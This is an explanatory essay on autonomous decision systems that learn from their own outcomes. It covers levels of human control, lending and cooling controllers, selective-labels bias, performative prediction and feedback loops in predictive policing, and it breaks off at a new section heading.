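# Autonomous decision systems that learn from their own results, and the case for limiting their autonomy

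## From giving advice to acting alone: the degrees of human control

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. It might recommend how much stock a shop should order or which tax returns are most worth auditing. An autonomous decision system does the same analysis but carries out the action it chooses, without a human command for each one. Many such systems also learn from the results and adjust how they choose the next action. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), places them at the end of two centuries of automation that began with mechanised production lines.

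Moving a program from advice to action can take little engineering, such as connecting its output to a payment system or a valve instead of a screen, but the consequences are significant. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes market transactions worth millions of dollars, and a medical system that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that gives the treatment itself through connected devices. The analysis may be identical in each pair. But a person has a chance to stop a bad recommendation before it does harm, if they notice the error, while a bad action may already have done its damage by the time anyone looks at it.

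### One loan, five steps

A consumer lender's credit model goes through the whole cycle slowly enough to follow each step. The lender collects data on an applicant's income, debts and credit score. A model trained on past loans uses this data to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay, and the later steps depend on this knowledge. The lender's software chooses by comparing the probability with a cut-off, then acts by paying out the money or sending a refusal. Over the following months, the borrower repays or stops paying, and the lender learns from the result by adding it to the data for the next version of the model.

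Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) write the same cycle in symbols in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. The applicant's features are x and the outcome is y. A learned function f turns x into a prediction ŷ. The decision d is 1 (grant the loan) if ŷ is at least the threshold ȳ, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.90, an applicant whose predicted probability of repaying is 0.93 gets the loan and one at 0.88 does not. Once the outcome is known, the pair (x, y) can be added to the training data, and retraining then changes f. Both x and y are imperfect proxies for what the lender cares about, the applicant's real capacity to repay.

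Engineers call a system closed-loop if its output returns to it as input, and open-loop if it doesn't. Lending is closed-loop, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay this lender, so the pair (x, y) reaches the training data only when d = 1. The lender's decisions therefore change the data it later learns from, which is called a feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can reinforce a model's biases, perpetuate them or even reduce them.

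Some lenders now run most of this cycle without people. Upstart (2026), an American company whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported 574,089 loans for the third quarter of the year. It describes more than 90% of its loans as fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". If that share held for the quarter, the software completed over 5,600 loans a day on its own. The share excludes applications that failed, and the partner banks' own staff may still have been involved in the automated loans.

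The learning step runs on the same scale, with more than 100 million repayment events in the training data, according to Upstart's *2025 Annual Report*. The report also says that Upstart filled in some of the missing outcomes by matching records of past applicants to similar loans taken out elsewhere, and so learned about people whom it had not approved or whose business it had not won. The model also adjusts to the economy. In November Upstart (2026) put its index of the economy's effect on credit losses at 1.53, or about 53% above what it would expect in a normal economy, up from 1.49 a month earlier. These readings feed into the approval and pricing of new loans, so two identical applicants a month apart could get different answers without a person reviewing either application.

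People still shape each loan decision by setting the threshold, choosing the data and deciding how often to recalibrate, but they never see the loan itself.

### Four jobs that a machine can take over separately

A much-cited scale by Sheridan and Verplank has ten levels, running from manual to automatic. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale with four, one each for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A designer can automate each of these functions to a different degree.

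At a bank, for instance, software may fetch the credit file and compute the probability of repayment unsupervised, after which a loan officer decides and a payment system moves the money. Three of the four functions are then almost wholly automatic, but the officer still makes the decision. Similarly, in a radiology department, software may mark the suspect areas on every scan while a doctor makes the diagnosis. By contrast, a plant operator who reads the gauges, judges the situation and presses a button to start an automatic shutdown sequence automates only the last function, carrying out the decision.

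A system can be highly automated in analysis and still leave a person in full charge of what happens, at least formally. But Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. An officer who once interviewed applicants and now agrees or disagrees with a number has a different job that requires different skills.

The four functions leave out the lender's fifth step, learning from the result. A lender using a system like Upstart's must decide separately how much human control to keep over that step. A bank can let its model retrain every night, or have analysts test and approve each new version. The choice matters even if an officer still reviews every loan, because with nightly retraining the advice the officer has come to trust may come from a different model from one week to the next.

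### Five roles for the user

The more recent *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents by the role that the user plays. It defines an AI agent as software built around one or more AI models that acts in some environment, for example by browsing the web or running code. The paper varies only the user's role, keeping the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

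When the user is an operator, they plan the research and do most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes lines of code, but acts only when the user requests or approves it. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. In the example, the user keeps the hypotheses and data analysis and gives the agent the reading. The user can take over any part at any time.

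When the user becomes a consultant, the agent plans and carries out most of the work and comes back with questions, such as which strand of the literature deserves a closer look. The user can pause it and request changes, but may no longer be able to take the controls or edit the output directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off for something consequential. For example, the agent would ask a consultant what the final report should look like, but would choose the format itself before asking an approver to confirm it. An observer receives the finished report, and until then can only read the activity log or shut the agent down.

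| User's role | Control the user must have | Examples, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Charge of the planning; no action without the user's call or approval | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| Collaborator | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
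| Approver | Approval of consequential actions; a say in which actions need it | Devin, SWE Agent |
| Observer | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

(OpenAI's product called Operator makes its user a collaborator, which is confusing but correct.)

Feng and colleagues match the human's role to the task and do not treat the bottom of the table as the goal. They recommend the operator's role for high-stakes expert work, where a wrong action has serious consequences and someone has to answer for it, and the approver's role for tasks with many small decisions where mistakes matter little. They also warn that people who only ever click "approve" may stop reading what they approve.

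### What a system can do and what it may do

The main claim of Feng and colleagues is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. In their example, one agent with one set of abilities can run at five levels of autonomy, so somebody chooses the level and the agent's abilities do not determine it. A crude program with a narrow, simple task can have much more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

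They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day and processes thousands of sums unsupervised.

Other researchers use "autonomy" to mean a capacity. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, treat it as a capacity to operate without external guidance, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it as a capacity to act without external direction or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, runs from A.0, where the system acts only as its principal (the person or body in charge of it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. In this sense, a system can become more autonomous just by becoming more capable.

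For questions of supervision, the sense of autonomy in Feng and colleagues is more useful. They define it as how much a system may do without a person's approval. A bank can grant that permission one day and withdraw it the next without any change in the model's skill. Because this definition separates permission from skill, a high test score does not by itself mean that anyone should let the system act alone.

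An agent's autonomy is harder to separate from its ability in practice than in theory. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then with increasing user involvement until it passes a set score. The less help it needs, the higher its level of autonomy. But one agent may need help because it was designed to ask, and another because it is not very good, and both would get the same grade. Risk does not always rise with the level of autonomy either, because a permission step protects people only to the extent that someone uses it to refuse. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" poses similar risks to one that earns money with no click at all.

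### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The most common way to classify human control uses fewer categories than the five roles, and an early version of it concerns weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, distinguished three kinds of robots: those that select targets and deliver force only on a human command, those that do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and those that do so without human input.

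The same terms apply outside warfare. A human is in the loop if an action needs a person's approval before it happens. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human is out of the loop if the system acts without anyone approving or supervising its actions. The practical difference between "in" and "on" is that if the person does nothing, perhaps because they are asleep or busy with another alarm, the action waits in the first case and goes ahead in the second.

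One organisation may need all of these degrees of control at once. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply them to critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. A smart grid balances its load within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve, so the human stays out of the loop and the grid relies on engineered safeguards. For predictive maintenance, they put a supervisor on the loop. Restoring service after a failure is a high-consequence decision, so they want a person to give explicit approval before the system acts. They add a further mode, human in command, in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds within which the system must work. The staff who set a lender's cut-off have a modest version of this role.

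Feng's roles do not match these terms exactly. An approver is in the loop for actions on the approval list and at best on the loop for everything else. An observer with an off switch is on the loop only in a weak sense, because they can correct one decision only by stopping all of them.

A system can also be labelled as human-supervised when the supervisor has little real control. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. A similar principle applies in data protection law. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish regulator AEPD, treats a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. Human control depends on whether the person has the time, information and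 authority to change the outcome.

The terms describe arrangements but do not settle which one a system should have. That choice raises three questions. The first is when a system that learns from its own results may act without a human command. A company that wants to drop an approval step could be asked for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The second is what oversight should remain once the approval step has gone, given that a supervisor may be too slow or too poorly informed to step in. The third is why people should keep some decisions that a machine might make as well or better. Human involvement can make decisions worse. Feng and colleagues allow that a user who cannot follow very complex material may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. Sharma and Pursiainen want people in command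 during a crisis, but concede that stress and information overload make human judgement worse then.

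## How a system turns data into decisions: a cooling controller step by step

The lender in the previous section waits months to find out whether a decision was right. A cooling plant's meters show the result within minutes, which makes it easier to follow a learning system there from sensor to action. The savings also matter, because cooling takes about 30 to 40% of the energy in a typical data centre (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

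### Google's data centres: from advice to direct control

Google started with a decision-support system. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, used readings already collected by thousands of sensors to train a set of neural networks to predict power usage effectiveness, which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more sets of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended setting would keep the plant within its operating limits. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a live test in which engineers switched the recommendations on and later off. With them on, the plant used 40% less energy for cooling.

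Operators checked these recommendations and carried them out by hand. They learned some new practices from them, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they told the developers that following the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the controller Google built in response. It reads the sensors every five minutes and sends its chosen actions straight to the plant, within limits that the operators set and with the old rules as a fallback.

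At launch, the new controller improved cooling efficiency by 12% over the historical baseline. Nine months later, the improvement was about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the growing amount of data, and say they deliberately confined the controller to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. But the seasons changed during those nine months, and the system learned, among other things, to use winter weather to make colder water. A comparison with a historical baseline can't show how much of the gain came from learning and how much from the cold.

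### One five-minute cycle

The two Google posts only outline the system. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) fully describes a closely related controller, BCOOLER, which runs the chiller plants of large commercial buildings. BCOOLER uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) from the measured results of past actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) does not classify Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning without a public source to confirm it. But Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say the core of their algorithm is similar to Google's system.

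A chiller plant cools the water that cools a building's air, and it releases the heat outdoors, usually through cooling towers. Hand-written rules normally determine which machines run and at what settings. BCOOLER makes most of those choices instead, while the equipment's own controllers still adjust the machines to reach each setting.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER receives 50 measurements, which the engineers selected from the 176 available. They include temperatures, water flow and whether each machine is on. An action has 12 dimensions, including the water temperature for each chiller, the flow through the condenser pumps and the number of cooling towers in use. The objective, the measured quantity that a system is built to raise or lower, is the plant's energy use.

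To choose well, the controller has to predict what each action would do. It uses a neural network that takes the 50 measurements and the 12 action values and produces 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 are quantities that have to stay within limits, such as the highest temperature the supply water will reach in that time.

BCOOLER has ten of these networks, together called an ensemble. They have the same design, but each starts from different random weights and receives the training data in a different order. Their predictions tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ for rare ones. The standard deviation of the ten predictions is therefore a rough measure of their uncertainty.

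The software then generates about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy the fixed rules on settings and runs all of them through the networks. It has about a minute to finish.

### The selection rule, with an example

Write μ for the average of the ten predictions and σ for their standard deviation, with the subscript E for energy and c for a constrained quantity whose upper limit is u. The choice then has two stages:

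1. Keep action a only if μ_c(a) + ασ_c(a) ≤ u for every constrained quantity.
2. With probability 1 − ε, take the remaining action with the lowest μ_E(a) + ασ_E(a). With probability ε, draw one of the remaining actions at random, with chances proportional to exp(β[−μ_E(a) + ασ_E(a)]).

Luo and colleagues set α to 1, ε to 0.05 and β to 0.01. The random draw is exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them.

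Suppose that the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and that three candidates are left to compare. The numbers here are invented.

| Action | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Temperature + σ | Power + σ | Power − σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 | 44.0 ± 0.5 | 44.5 | 410 | 390 |
| B | 380 ± 40 | 44.2 ± 0.6 | 44.8 | 420 | 340 |
| C | 360 ± 10 | 44.7 ± 0.6 | 45.3 | – | – |

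The controller rules out C, despite its having the lowest predicted power, because its predicted temperature exceeds the limit once the uncertainty is added. B has lower predicted power than A on average, but the networks' predictions for B vary so much that its cautious score is 420, higher than A's 410. The controller therefore picks A in 95% of cycles.

In the other 5% of cycles, uncertainty raises an action's score. The scores become −390 for A and −340 for B. With β at 0.01, the odds are e^0.5 to 1 in favour of B, which gives B a chance of about 62% in these cycles and about 3% overall. If the controller picks B, the next readings show whether it was cheaper. A day has 288 five-minute cycles, so an exploration rate of 5% gives about 14 of these small experiments a day.

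Each day the engineers' software retrains the networks with the newest data, and the new predictions determine the next day's policy. One day adds only about 300 readings, which is little evidence for judging a new version.

The first stage protects the building only as well as the networks predict future temperatures and flows. Luo and colleagues state that the controller respects the limits on these if the prediction model is correct. Rules on the settings themselves don't depend on these predictions, because software can check a setting before sending it.

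### Where people still decide

BCOOLER uses rules written by its engineers, rather than its learned model, to choose how many chillers to run. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once in two hours, and the model predicts only 15 minutes ahead, so it can't predict whether the building will need a chiller again in an hour. The engineers also gave BCOOLER no control over the order in which the chillers take turns, because the effects of that order unfold over weeks.

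People also had to write down the limits, 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the measurements, which was slow work. A facility manager can easily recognize when something is wrong, but these managers had never needed to list every such situation in advance, let alone in mathematical form. Some of the first constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others were too strict, which the engineers noticed when a comparison showed the old controller doing things that BCOOLER was not allowed to do. They then relaxed those constraints together with Trane, the company that provided the building management system.

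This supports Parasuraman and colleagues' point that automation changes human work. Instead of approving a setting every five minutes, people had to anticipate what a bad setting would look like.

### Three months at each of two sites

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER at a university campus and at a mixed-use building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been unreliable because cooling demand depends heavily on the weather and on how many people are in the building. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's settings would still affect the results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load.

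Over about three months at each site, BCOOLER saved 9% of the energy at the first and 13% at the second. It kept to the limits about as well as the old controller, which also broke some of them at times. Trane's engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial, so the savings might be larger compared with an average plant.

The savings were greater in cool weather and at low load, because the controller has fewer choices when the machines are close to full capacity. Some of the savings came from changing the temperature of the condenser water. The old controller held it fixed, while BCOOLER usually made it colder, which used more power in the cooling towers but saved a larger amount in the chillers.

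A chiller's faulty thermometer read 2°F higher than the master thermometer for the supply water, so a setting of 45°F produced water at 43°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F, the highest temperature allowed. An operator who looked only at the setting might well have thought it broke the limit and overridden it.

The cumulative savings grew during the trial, as they had at Google. Luo and colleagues offer three possible explanations: more data, software fixes made along the way, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. They couldn't separate these because testing one version of the controller against another would have taken too long. The trial is good evidence that the whole package (networks, hand-written rules and regular attention from engineers) beat a well-tuned rule-based controller, but much weaker evidence of what the daily learning contributed.

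### Why the old records were poor teachers

Before the trial, the team had up to a year of records from the rule-based controller. Networks trained on these records predicted energy use accurately, but when the engineers changed one of the action inputs and held everything else fixed, the prediction often did not change. The networks had learned to forecast energy use from the weather and the load, and to ignore the actions.

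The cause was that the old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed, and the rest changed only when conditions did. Suppose the rules always add a second pump on hot days. Energy use is then higher whenever the second pump runs, but the records contain no hot day with one pump, so they can't show whether the pump or the heat is responsible. A model's predictions for hot days with one pump therefore don't affect how well it fits the records. Ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal the problem, because they are based on the same narrow set of actions.

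To fix this, the engineers wrote tests based on their knowledge of the equipment. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one when the load is about 200 tons (a measure of cooling), but less when it is 800. They collected a few dozen such relationships and scored each new model by how closely it reproduced them. This score became the main factor in whether they deployed a model. They also gave the networks fewer inputs and grouped the predictions so that each group used only the inputs relevant to it. The team accepted that this sometimes made the forecasts less accurate.

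The model still had not learned some relationships, including the effect of the number of condenser pumps, which use a lot of power. The team then discarded the old controller's records, although there were roughly ten times as many of them, and trained only on BCOOLER's own. The smaller dataset was more useful because its actions were more varied.

Other engineers have faced the same problem and disagree about how to solve it. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that started with little prior knowledge and experimented on a live server floor. After a few hours, it could regulate the floor safely. University of Waterloo lecture slides on the paper, *Data center cooling using model predictive control*, report that the controller was also more cost-effective than those built on data collected without experimenting.

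Zhan and colleagues consider this kind of live trial and error nearly impossible in a commercial data centre because overheating could disrupt the servers. They trained their controller only on existing records, which they too describe as limited and narrow, and built physical laws into the model to make up for the gaps. In 2,000 hours of live experiments, the controller saved 14 to 21% of the cooling energy without breaching a safety limit. So a system can learn something useful from narrow records if knowledge from elsewhere supplies what they leave out.

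### Correlation and effect: the asthma patients

To choose an action, a system needs to estimate what that action would cause, but records of past decisions show only what tended to happen alongside it. Confusing the two wastes some electricity in a cooling plant but could kill patients in a hospital. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project on patients with pneumonia.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a project to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. One of the project's programs learned rules that people could read, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

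Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than the general population, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home, removing the care that had made them appear low-risk.

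Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and 25% would die without it. If all of them received it, the records contain only the 5% death rate. A model can predict that rate perfectly and still give disastrous advice, because the choice between hospital and home depends on the missing 25% rate.

In statistical notation, the model estimates E[y | x], the average outcome y among past patients with features x under the care they received. The hospital needs E[y | x, do(a)], the average outcome if doctors gave treatment a to everyone with those features. The two can differ when past doctors chose treatments for reasons related to patients' prospects, as doctors are supposed to do. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) makes the general point that a low predicted risk under current care does not justify withholding that care.

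On one of the project's datasets, neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, a much simpler method, scoring 0.86 against 0.77. (The score is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived.) Yet the project team judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. It had learned the same error about asthma, but the error was a single weight that people could see and change. The team could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they worried about similar errors that they couldn't see. For instance, pregnant women might also look safe because they had received aggressive treatment.

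Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets, and it reproduced the asthma pattern. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The researchers suspected the same cause but couldn't confirm it, because the answer depends on how doctors had treated those patients.

The cooling engineers could test a doubtful relationship by varying the setting and reading the meter. Doctors usually can't do this, since it is rarely ethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get better data. So experiments can gradually replace what the engineers know about the equipment, but in a hospital somebody who knows how the records came about has to check what the model learned from them before anyone acts on it.

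### Learning controllers in live use since then

Recent trials in real buildings support the claim that learning controllers save energy, but the savings are less certain than the headline figures suggest. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports on two controllers that each ran for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. One used reinforcement learning and continued to adapt. The other planned ahead with a fixed model engineers had fitted beforehand. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, the learning controller cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and the fixed-model controller cut it by 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%). These intervals overlap so much that the trial does not show that either controller was better.

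The learner also kept the house cooler, which may explain part of its saving. The occupants reported discomfort three times, once during the learner's early adaptation phase. The learner's clearest advantage was that it took less work to install. The researchers estimate that installing it in another house would take about six days, compared with nine for the fixed model.

The measured saving also depends on where researchers put the meter. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates a controller that runs one quarter of a building during five very cold days. The controller cuts the heating cost in its own zone from $10.17 to $8.34, a saving of 18%. But the cooler zone draws heat through the walls from the rest of the building, where the cost rises by $1.21. The whole building saves 62 cents out of $40.66, or 1.5%.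 In a review of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings, 46 involved control of only part of a building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this heat flow.

BCOOLER served whole buildings, so this error does not apply to it. However, its objective counted the energy used by the chiller plant but not by the fans that move air around the building. It would not have penalized a setting that saved power in the plant but made the fans use more.

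*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a September 2026 review, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. It also finds that researchers rarely connect a model's forecasting accuracy to the energy it saves, a gap BCOOLER's engineers discovered in their first networks. Rawat finds few confirmed deployments of reinforcement learning across industries. In most of them the learner controls one narrow part of an established system, and the gains are typically one or two per cent, so 9% and 13% are large by comparison.

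The main exception Rawat describes is at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. By October 2025, a learned policy managed restocking for every product the company handles on its Tmall platform, more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses. Compared with a simulation of the previous policy, the full rollout that April cut the time stock sits in a warehouse by one to two days without more products selling out. Alibaba's designers limited the network to setting a target stock level. The order is that target minus the stock already in the warehouse or on its way, or zero if the result is negative. Staff can therefore check whether the target makes sense, even though they don't approve each order.

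## What goes wrong when a system learns from the results of its own decisions

BCOOLER learned more from its own records than from the old controller's, because it tried varied settings and a meter recorded the result of each. A system learns less well from its own decisions when it never sees some of the results, or when those decisions change the people whose data it learns from. Its errors can then persist or grow even as it collects more data.

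### The applicants a lender never hears from again

A lender finds out whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same gap in hiring, where an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. Bail decisions also have this gap, because a court can't observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome that a model learns to predict.

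Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $900, so lending is profitable when the probability of repayment is above 90%. A thousand self-employed people apply each year, and 92% of them would repay. The model estimates 85% from a small early sample, so the lender refuses them all. It gives up an average profit of $20 a loan, or $20,000 a year, and 920 people who would have repaid get no loan. Next year's training data contain no new self-employed borrowers, so the estimate stays at 85%.

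The lender would notice and correct the opposite error. If the model estimated 92% and the truth was 85%, the lender would approve the loans, see about 150 defaults in a thousand and lower its estimate. Over time, most of the remaining errors are therefore estimates that are too harsh, and the lender can't find them by checking the model's accuracy on its own borrowers.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a small example that a lender's model can become badly wrong about most applicants when it learns only from those it accepts. Every applicant in the example would repay. Nine in ten are type −1 and the rest are type +1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum B. Raising θ increases the predicted probability of repayment for type +1 and lowers it for type −1. If the lender could see everyone's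 outcomes, the best choice would be θ = 0, which treats both types alike. But a lender that starts with any θ above 0 accepts only type +1, sees them all repay and retrains θ up to B. If B is 5, the model then gives type −1 applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would.

Statisticians can often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this often fails with selective labels, even if the data include everything relevant about each person. A strict cut-off may exclude some kinds of people entirely, leaving nobody to give more weight to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds a complication for records of human decisions. A judge may have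 released a defendant because of something not in the file, so released and detained defendants with identical files may still differ.

The most direct remedy is exploration, in which the lender approves a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and waits to see how many repay. Fifty loans would not be enough. With a true repayment rate of 92%, the share repaid in a sample of 50 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce 85%. With 400 loans, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. But if the model was right and the rate is 85%, those 400 loans lead to about 60 defaults and cost the lender $20,000.

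BCOOLER's random actions could at worst waste some electricity, since it chose them only from settings it predicted would be safe. A bad exploratory loan leaves a person with a debt they can't pay and a damaged credit record, while the benefit goes to the lender and later applicants. This is experimenting on people, though the borrowers asked for the money and the lender can keep the loans small. In bail, exploring would mean releasing a random selection of defendants whom the court considers dangerous, which would also put other people at risk without their consent. Refusing to explore also harms people, like the 920 applicants, but nobody can identify them.

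Some remedies avoid the experiment by using knowledge from elsewhere. Upstart matches past applicants to similar loans from other lenders. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using human experts' judgement where the experts consistently agree. Valdrighi and colleagues keep the refused applicants in the training data with a range for each person's probability of repaying, and train the model for the worst case within that range. In their lending experiments, this performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known. However, someone still has to supply a range narrow enough to be useful, since a range of 0 to 100% is always correct but adds very little information.

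### Predictions that change what they predict

A lender's decisions can also change outcomes. If a bank thinks a customer is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's notation, a model with parameters θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ). Retraining fits the next model to the data the last one produced.

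For example, a shop forecasts a product's weekly sales and displays as many units as the forecast predicts. A fuller display attracts more buyers. Suppose average sales are a + b × forecast, where a is what the shop would sell with no display and b is the number of extra sales for each unit on display. Each week the shop retrains its forecasting model, and the new forecast is last week's average sales.

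With a = 10 and b = 0.5, a forecast that starts at 0 goes to 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on. It settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. In general, the settling point is a/(1 − b), and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by b. With b = 1.2, the distance grows by a fifth each time. The forecasts go to 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and 74.4, and keep rising until something outside the formula stops them, such as the size of the shop.

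The general theorem has the same form. Let ε measure how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss, which is the penalty for errors, and let β measure how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. With squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of b, so the shop's forecast settles if b is between −1 and 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's conditions fails.

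Retraining can also go back and forth forever. In one of Perdomo's examples, any forecast of at least ½ makes the outcome 0 and any lower forecast makes it 1, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 0 and 1. A traffic forecast could behave like this if every warning of a jam sent all drivers to another road. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports a result by Farina and Perdomo that helps in such cases. If the training method's average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, choosing at random among the models the method has produced is close to stable, however people respond.

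Another remedy is to penalise large parameter values, which weakens the loop. If the shop with b = 1.2 adds a penalty of half the square of the forecast, the next forecast becomes (10 + 1.2 × forecast)/1.5. The forecast settles at about 33, but the shop then sells 50, so the penalty has made the loop stable by keeping the forecast too low.

Even without a penalty, stability only means that a model's predictions match the outcomes they help to cause. For example, a bank's model can be stable when it predicts that some customers are likely to default, the bank charges them high rates as a result, and those rates help push many of them into default.

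### Patrols sent to where earlier patrols found crime

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where officers go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two areas of a town. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

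If crime is equally common in both areas, the system never learns this. If the model starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in an area is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100%.

Suppose that a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. By the researchers' standard, patrols should match each area's share of crime, so B should get about 52% of them. But in the model every patrol eventually goes to B. At an even split, B produces 52.4% of the new records. Once B has 52.4% of the patrols, it produces 54.8% of the records, and so on. The crime rates never change in this model, so the error comes entirely from the records.

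Ensign and colleagues also simulated the process with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. The one with more incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it received all of them. Giving equal weight to crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where officers are, reduced the error but didn't remove it. The researchers then ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, and its allocations varied greatly from run to run.

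Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols find before PredPol learns from them. If one area gets 90% of the patrols and another gets 10%, the correction removes 90% of the crimes officers discover in the first area and 10% in the second. In the simulations, the patrols then centred on the right split. The correction changes only PredPol's input, not the software. But it assumes that patrols discover crime, and residents report it, at rates that reflect how much crime there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that the correction might then fail.

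### A medical model can stay accurate while its use harms patients

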